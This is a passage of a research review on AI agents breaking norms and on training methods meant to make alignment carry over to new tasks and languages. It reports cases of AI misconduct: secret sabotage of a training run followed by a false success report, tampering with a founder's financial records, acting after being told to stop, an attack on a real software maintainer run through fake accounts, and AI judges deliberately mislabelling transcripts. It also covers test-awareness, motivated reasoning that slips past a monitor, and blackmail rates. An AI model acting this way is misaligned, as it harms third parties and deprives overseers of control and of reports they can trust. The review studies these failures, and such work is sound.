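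The new simulations covered 14 models from six developers. An AI auditor played the human roles and simulated the results of the model's actions, and GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes. In one scenario, a model running experiments at an AI lab has objected to a planned training run, but the project lead has told it the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly swapped a file so the run would have no effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

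In another scenario, a founder is closing a startup, and the company's files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It left the payment out of a reply to an investor who asked about the figure, and later deleted the payment from the list of assets. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a different run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

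A third scenario has the model discover that its company is overstating a product's safety. The table shows how often six of the models broke a norm, out of 20 runs each:

| Model | Secretly changed the training run | Openly changed or blocked it without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Leaked the safety concern outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
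| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Good conduct in one scenario did not reliably predict good conduct in another. Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records, but it interfered with the training run more than half the time. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits both behaviours, since it requires models to refuse illicit requests and not to act as enforcers of law or morality. In chat, a model that objects to a request can do little except decline it. Training on comparisons of chat replies may therefore teach a model when to object without teaching it to do no more than decline.

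Lynch and colleagues also tested models as AI judges, the role they play when AI feedback replaces human raters. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an objection to mass surveillance, and labeled whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt warned that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that answering yes would have that effect, the rate was 3.3%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time under the first warning, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, so careful wording helps a good deal. With the looser definition, it had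 partly applied its own values instead of the standard it was given.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

These scenarios are contrived. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced failures and adjusted the details to particular models, so the rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The rates also can't be used to rank the models. Even a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16% (95% confidence interval).

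But similar behaviour has occurred outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code. Experiments can also make a model look better than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs on the training scenario, and it committed secret sabotage in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight.

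### Asking a model what it would do

An easier way to assess a model is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are a poor basis for judging agents. In one of their examples, from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. The survey questions that Zhang and colleagues used to score models' values are a similar kind of evidence.

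Inferring from a model's answers that it will behave safely in use requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold. A scaffold is the software that feeds a language model information, structures its planning and turns its outputs into actions. The second, situation-generalisation, is that the model's behaviour holds across the real situations that matter.

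Scaffold-generalisation could fail because an agent gets different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine a questionnaire in which a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about a new model. None of these states that the agent will be replaced or presents copying itself as a decision. A model could therefore answer the questionnaire correctly but fail to detect the same decision when acting as an agent.

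The outputs also differ, since a questionnaire usually offers a few prepared answers, while an agent with a keyboard and mouse can in principle do anything a remote worker can. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point to differences in how the model interacts with its environment and processes information. An agent sees the results of its actions and may spend hours on a plan, so a small early mistake can affect every later step. A questionnaire also relies on the model being able and inclined to report accurately what it would do.

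A model may fail to follow learned norms in new situations even if it was tested as a complete agent. No test covers every situation, and a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same structure in current alignment training. If raters reward good responses to described dilemmas, training directly improves those responses, and developers have to hope that the model's conduct improves too. This is a reason for doubt, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalisation an open empirical question. Psychologists trust a questionnaire about extraversion if its results match how extraverted people are in daily life. Researchers could validate a safety questionnaire in the same way, but they would have to compare a model's answers with its actions.

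### Why practice on some tasks may not be enough

Developers can avoid relying on the first assumption by training agents on agentic tasks. They still can't train on every task, and safe conduct may carry over to new tasks less well than competence does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap is partly due to the nature of safety. Two tasks can require nearly the same steps but very different precautions. The clinic's agent, for example, sends a test result in much the same way as an appointment reminder, but a result sent to the wrong person does far more damage.

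Their theory concerns a much simpler agent, which controls a system whose state x changes according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + D w(t)

Here u is the agent's action, w is an outside disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for different departures from the target state. For each task, the best action is a matrix K(Q) multiplied by the current state. An ordinary teacher chooses K(Q) to maximise the expected reward, while a safe teacher chooses it to maximise the reward under the worst disturbances within a limit on total size.

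The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the right behaviour can change from one task to another:

L = the largest possible value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

An agent that has learned K perfectly for one task can still make errors when it applies K unchanged to a new task. If the new task is at a distance of 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 when L is 1, but could be as large as 2 when L is 20. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, L can be arbitrarily larger for the safe teacher than for the ordinary one. Earlier research links a larger L to harder generalisation.

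Slutzky and colleagues ran experiments in three settings. The first used the system in the theory. In the second, they trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter to different places while avoiding risky regions or coping with disturbances. In the third, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 language model to manage customer records while avoiding banned situations and handling risks that arose. In each setting, one agent imitated a safe teacher and another imitated a teacher that ignored safety. They measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's, because safety requirements change how much reward is available and comparing rewards could have been misleading. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to match on new tasks.

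The agents learned only from demonstrations, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether training with feedback has the same problem. L also describes the worst case, and a linear system is very different from a language model. The theory seems most relevant to norms that require different things in different tasks, such as how much checking is enough. It gives less reason to expect trouble with a rule that stays the same in every task, such as leaving uninvolved people's computers alone, although an agent did break that rule in July 2026.

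### An attack during a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5.

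In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

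During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple misunderstanding explained its behaviour by replaying the run with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the code. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

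After about four additions giving facts that made the attack wrong, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

This is close to the comparison that the questionnaire argument requires. The model had the same notes in both cases, so a lack of information can't explain why its answers and actions differed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

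They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no for poor reasons. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would mean the attack could continue. Training that rewards finished tasks might favour such reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect, since they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

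In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning described its actions as acceptable.

### One model or many?

The real attack involved only one model, which was running without its usual cyber safeguards on a task that called for hacking. In the replays, however, five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Asking about harm may itself prompt a more cautious answer.

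Järviniemi and colleagues then measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider across 100 other simulated security tasks:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
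| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate does not always mean that a model followed the norm. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

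The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that the task was an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment, because the newer models might still attack when they do not recognise a test.

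## What kind of training carries over to new situations?

In Lynch and colleagues' 2025 simulations of a company's email agent, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. In the longer technical version of that post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compare the kinds of training they tried. Some training reduced misconduct mainly in situations that resembled the training data, while other training also reduced it in quite different situations. Developers need the second kind because they can't train an agent on every situation it will meet.

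### What Claude 4's training left out

Kutasov and colleagues first considered three explanations for the blackmail. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded bad conduct, training for skills such as coding might have had side effects, or the alignment training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was chat-based RLHF without tool use. A prompt in which an email agent discovers it is about to be shut down reads more like the opening of a dramatic story than a chat, and the model apparently continued the story.

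Several results support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if training had mostly shaped the Claude character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of misconduct, even though the later fine-tuning stayed the same and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A small-scale version of the post-training slightly reduced misconduct, so the post-training does not seem to have rewarded it. But that run focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence against side effects from training for skills.

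### Near-copies of the test

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not use the unethical method, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model from Claude's RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model also judged conduct poorly in such settings.

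The team then sampled responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaves well in both sets of responses, but with the instructions it more often discusses its ethical obligations instead of just passing over the chance to misbehave. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

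The reasons may help by clarifying which norm a demonstration illustrates. In one response that gives reasons, the assistant says that changing the data "would constitute falsification of records". That reason also applies to a clinic's agent that could edit a patient's record to justify a prescription.

Even the better version had a drawback, since it could make test scores misleading. Developers use a few tests to estimate how a model behaves in many situations they cannot test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations of every kind, and the only test is about blackmail. Training on blackmail scenarios might lower the rate to 1% on the test and leave it at 20% everywhere else. The test score, which was a fair estimate of the agent's general conduct before training, would then greatly understate how often it misbehaves.

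Training on near-copies did not improve results on Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on such copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

### Advice to a person with a dilemma

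The most efficient dataset was the least like the test. In its conversations, a user asks the assistant for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant takes no action itself. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approvals. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

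Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on the advice also did best on the broader assessment.

The quality of the responses mattered a lot. Claude drafted each response with instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant section. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than before training. Skipping a similar step that improved the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

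The unrewritten advice behind the 19% result did much worse than near-copies with reasons, though probably on much less text. Being unlike the test therefore cannot be what made the advice data efficient. Kutasov and colleagues describe no similar rewriting step for the near-copies, and such a step might have reduced the amount of near-copy data needed too. Training on data unlike the test is still useful because the test can then measure whether the training carries over to new situations.

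Training data close to the problem also caused trouble in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). The paper first trained on failed and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalised poorly to new jailbreaks, so it switched to data modelled on the advice set.

Variety helped in reinforcement learning too. Kutasov and colleagues added to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation). The model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

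### Documents before demonstrations

If a few demonstrations fit several norms, a developer can try to settle in advance which one the model will learn. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict invented documents, such as articles and reports, that discuss its model spec and the reasons behind it.

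In the first experiment, two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B were trained on documents about different specs. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned identically on conversations that expressed these preferences. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

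Bayes' rule offers a rough analogy. Take the earlier medical corrections, which fit both "correct false beliefs" and "be cautious about medicine":

odds after the examples = odds before × (fit with the first norm / fit with the second)

If the examples fit both norms equally well, the fraction is 1, and the odds stay the same however many examples there are. If documents have already moved the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of correcting false beliefs, the examples leave them at 9:1.

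Li and colleagues then turned to the scenarios in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. Their comparison was the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model trains on responses that include reasoning about a written spec. The table shows the average rate of misconduct:

| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative alignment | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
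| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The combination of documents and demonstrations did far better than either alone. The demonstrations were single exchanges without tools, so the agentic format was new to the models. The subject was not new, because the spec discussed self-preservation at length, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

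Models trained with the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. But at the largest scale, Qwen3-32B did about as well with only demonstrations and reasoning, and both versions came close to zero. The documents may mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and only a harder test could show whether they also improve the models' final conduct.

Li and colleagues also compared versions of a spec that shared the same five rules. Adding explanations of the rules or more detailed subrules improved conduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. This gives some support to Anthropic's preference for explained values over bare rules, but the test covers only one kind of dilemma.

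Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit on a larger scale. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's content less well when the same information was presented as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that a model learns facts from documents, but may learn from question-and-answer data that the assistant tends to make such things up. When they applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to several versions of a small model, the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others.

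### When the documents did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

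On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In chat tests, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and the versions trained on either did at least as well as the one trained on neither. In agentic tests, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that documents about misconduct may make the subject more salient, so the model later learns good conduct more easily.

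These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, whose documents also did little without demonstrations of good conduct afterwards. Good and bad documents produced clearly different results in only two chat tests. One was the blackmail test, where the good documents did better, so a developer who looked only at blackmail would have concluded that the documents worked.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried training Gemini 3 Flash on documents and on advice conversations. The conversations improved the model's results on all four of the team's safety tests, which included a simulated therapy client with delusions and an email agent under threat. The documents improved results on most of the tests, but only after many weeks in which they produced no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits before they reliably showed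 them in conversation, so a model that can recite its spec may not follow it.

The team wrote example conversations in which the model asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" Before training begins, the team now has a language model search each dataset for patterns that occur too often.

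### Dilemmas that a model writes for itself

Writing and checking such data usually takes a stronger model or a careful team. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could write and check its own data, given a list of subjects and a spec adapted from Claude's constitution.

The model wrote dilemmas in pairs that differ in one fact. For the clinic's agent, a relative could ask for a patient's test results, with the patient's written consent in one version and without it in the other. Each dilemma came with criteria for a good response. The model then checked that the criteria were consistent with the spec, that a sample response met them, and that the pair was hard enough for the model to fail at least one version. This produced 7,137 pairs.

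The model also graded its own responses, using two rewards:

reward = share of the dilemma's criteria met × share of the spec's eight sections followed

The reward multiplies two scores, so a response that meets three of four criteria and follows seven of eight sections gets 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66, and a response that scores zero on either part gets nothing. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues used this reward with GRPO. For SFT, they sampled 16 responses to each dilemma with the spec in the prompt, kept the best one that followed the whole spec, and removed the spec from the prompt before training.

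All the training data consisted of single exchanges. The tests included tool use and conversations with several turns, and all scores are out of 100:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment: unethical acts by an agent facing replacement | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| AgentHarm: how far an agent carries out harmful requests | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
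| InstrumentalEval: pursuit of goals such as evading shutdown | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval: correct final answers after a challenge (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

The first result is by far the most impressive, and its subject is the closest to the training data. A third of the categories behind the dilemmas concern a model with a reason to protect itself or its goals, or to avoid oversight. The score on AgentHarm, in which users ask for harmful actions, improved by only about a third. The InstrumentalEval score is hard to interpret because refusals lower it, and lower scores count as better. With its reasoning switched off, the original model refused more and scored 17.1, better than either trained version with reasoning on.

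The elaborate dilemmas also contributed less than readers might infer from the headline figure. Zhang and colleagues made a version of deliberative alignment with simpler prompts, which the model wrote without the spec, criteria or checks. With SFT, this version cut the Agentic Misalignment score to 11.6, achieving about 90% of SIGMA's improvement. With reinforcement learning, the score was 25.1. Most of the benefit on this test therefore seems to come from training the model on its own reasoning about the spec.

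SFT matched reinforcement learning on two of SIGMA's tests and beat it on the other two. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that pretraining and SFT together seem to account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, although it does not extend that claim to other models. SFT probably did well partly because it trains the model to imitate responses written with the spec in view, so the desired reasoning is in the training data from the start. But SFT also trains the model's written reasoning directly, whereas SIGMA's reinforcement learning grades only the final response. Training the reasoning directly might make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

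Both rewards were necessary. With the spec reward alone, the AgentHarm score rose to 26.7, worse than before training. With the criteria alone, results on Agentic Misalignment hardly improved. The choice of spec mattered too. A spec with only the safety principles reduced misconduct most, but the agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Reducing the spec to the titles of its principles made training less effective.

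The improvement also depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the SFT version's Agentic Misalignment score rose from 3.8 to 38.4, still well below the original model's 84.0. A developer who turns off reasoning to save money would therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested whether reinforcement learning can do something similar as part of a much larger training run. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and criteria for a good response in each conversation. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. The comparison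 model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three declines. The tests differed in format from the training data, and some measured cheating on programming tasks or deceptive use of tools.

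Three further experiments help explain the gains:

- **Health only.** When the 5% covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. Given impossible programming tasks, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the comparison model.
- **No health or science.** When the 5% left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.
- **The same conversations with a different reward.** When the reward was for general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. With the original reward, seven did.

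The last experiment separates the topic of the data from the standard used to judge it. The model had to be rewarded for handling honesty and risk well; training on data that only discussed them was not enough. This fits the earlier finding that general preference data does little to align a model with particular norms.

Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The new model was also less affected by a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser, which lowered its average score on health tests by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the comparison model. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally.

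Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good conduct depend on a few shared traits. Across OpenAI's models, however, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, which is more than chance but very weak. A model's score on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another, even if training can improve many scores at once.

### Predicting what will carry over

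Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and wanted to predict the side effects in advance, because training a model just to discover them is expensive. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as honesty towards third parties, and had enough preference data to train on 49 of them. They then measured each trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions. This gave a 49-by-66 table of effects for each combination of model and training method.

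To make a prediction, they had the base model write responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. One method takes the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two sets of responses as the direction for that value. Values with similar directions should change together. The best methods of this kind reached the correlation of 0.45 mentioned earlier. The best possible prediction of this kind would have reached about 0.89, because these methods give one similarity score for each pair of values, while training on the first value can affect the second more or less than training on the second affects the first.

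A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, but that is enough to suggest which side effects to test for first.

Liu and colleagues also used the directions to study whole specs. They drew up 64 lists of six values and trained a separate model on each. For each list, they calculated coherence, the average similarity across its 15 pairs of values. They then inserted a response that violated the list into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models with more coherent lists returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence based on the wording of the values did not predict this reliably.

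An assistant needs both honesty and compassion even if they sometimes conflict, so a developer can't simply choose the most coherent list. Developers could still use the measure to find where a spec needs more examples of how to balance its values.

Harmful training spreads in a partly predictable way too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, in all twelve settings tested, models trained on data such as insecure code or bad medical advice misbehaved less on prompts whose internal representations were further from those of the training prompts. If good conduct spreads in the same way, a model's internal representations of advice conversations and a blackmail test may be more similar than the two seem to a human reader. This is a guess, because the study covers only harmful training.

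### Who ran the tests, and on what

Most of these results come from developers testing their own methods, often on their own models. Google DeepMind tried Anthropic's method without having a stake in it, so its mixed results with documents are a useful correction. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used open-weight models, so outsiders can repeat their experiments. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training and may become less effective as models grow more capable. They also don't fully understand why the methods work.

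The experiments by Kutasov, Li, Zhang and Google DeepMind's team all relied partly on scenarios from the same 2025 study or variants of them, so a method that happens to suit an email agent facing replacement would look good in all four. The scenarios have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned about them in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the scenarios were published, but it could have affected Qwen3.6-27B, which came out in April 2026.

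In other tests, models failed in ways that the blackmail scores did not predict. For example, Sonnet 4.6 interfered with a training run, and Mythos 5 attacked a software project. Anthropic thinks behaviour like Mythos 5's attack is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

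Training on a constitution can also increase misalignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, after reinforcement learning on sets of rules. The share of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to 32.5% with bare rules and to 40.5% with rules that came with an explanation of the values behind them, so the explanations did not prevent the problem in this case. None of the models became egregiously misaligned, and some of the flagged answers were only politically sensitive.

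Models may also behave well because they recognise a test, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in some runs of the blackmail scenario. Zhang and colleagues leave this possibility to future research. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed it most directly, with 16 tests built from real user traffic. Their model did better than the comparison model on 14 of them, so recognising artificial tests can't explain all of its improvement. But the average gain on these 16 tests was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or part of the larger gain may depend on the model noticing that it is being tested.

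## Do the norms survive other languages and further training?

A model that learned a norm mostly in English also has to follow it when a patient writes in Swahili. It has to follow the norm after later training too, because developers keep adding skills to their models and other companies fine-tune open-weight models for their own products.

### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models the same requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of it. Six low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer, each make up less than 0.1%. The table shows how many harmful requests the models refused:

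| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

In the seven languages between these groups, the average refusal rate was 78.9%. The AI judge tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues identified the direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in the high-resource languages, and scored every request along it. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower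 overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

Strengthening this signal restored many, but not all, refusals. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to set the threshold, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The models had therefore learned something about harm that carried over to these languages, but it did not reliably determine whether they refused.

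*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts more weight on recognition. It finds that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the representations of safety that models learned in English, though its evidence is correlational. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a weak signal can still rank requests correctly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions work broadly across languages if they are taken from one in which the model is at least partly aligned, but that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any language.

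### What English training achieves by itself

Tests of finished models cannot show how much English training contributed, because developers may also have trained the models in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models from which others had removed the tendency to refuse, then used DPO to teach refusal again. The English dataset had 2,889 comparisons, and the full dataset had the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The first group of languages is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

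| Training | 8B, first group | 8B, second group | 70B, first group | 70B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Training in English carried over well to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is not enough, but they base this mainly on the larger model, which gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. In the second group of languages, the smaller model did better when trained on English alone than on all 12 languages.

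These results may overstate how well English training transfers. The original Llama models had already undergone safety training, and traces of it may have survived its removal. The same process also generated both the test requests and the training data. Even Latvian has far more text online than Yoruba. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that RLHF reduced harmful outputs by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

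### Giving in, or not knowing

A model that agrees in Swahili that antibiotics cure colds may be sycophantic, or it may lack the relevant knowledge in Swahili. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in 38 languages. They gave six models an opinionated prompt with two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token.

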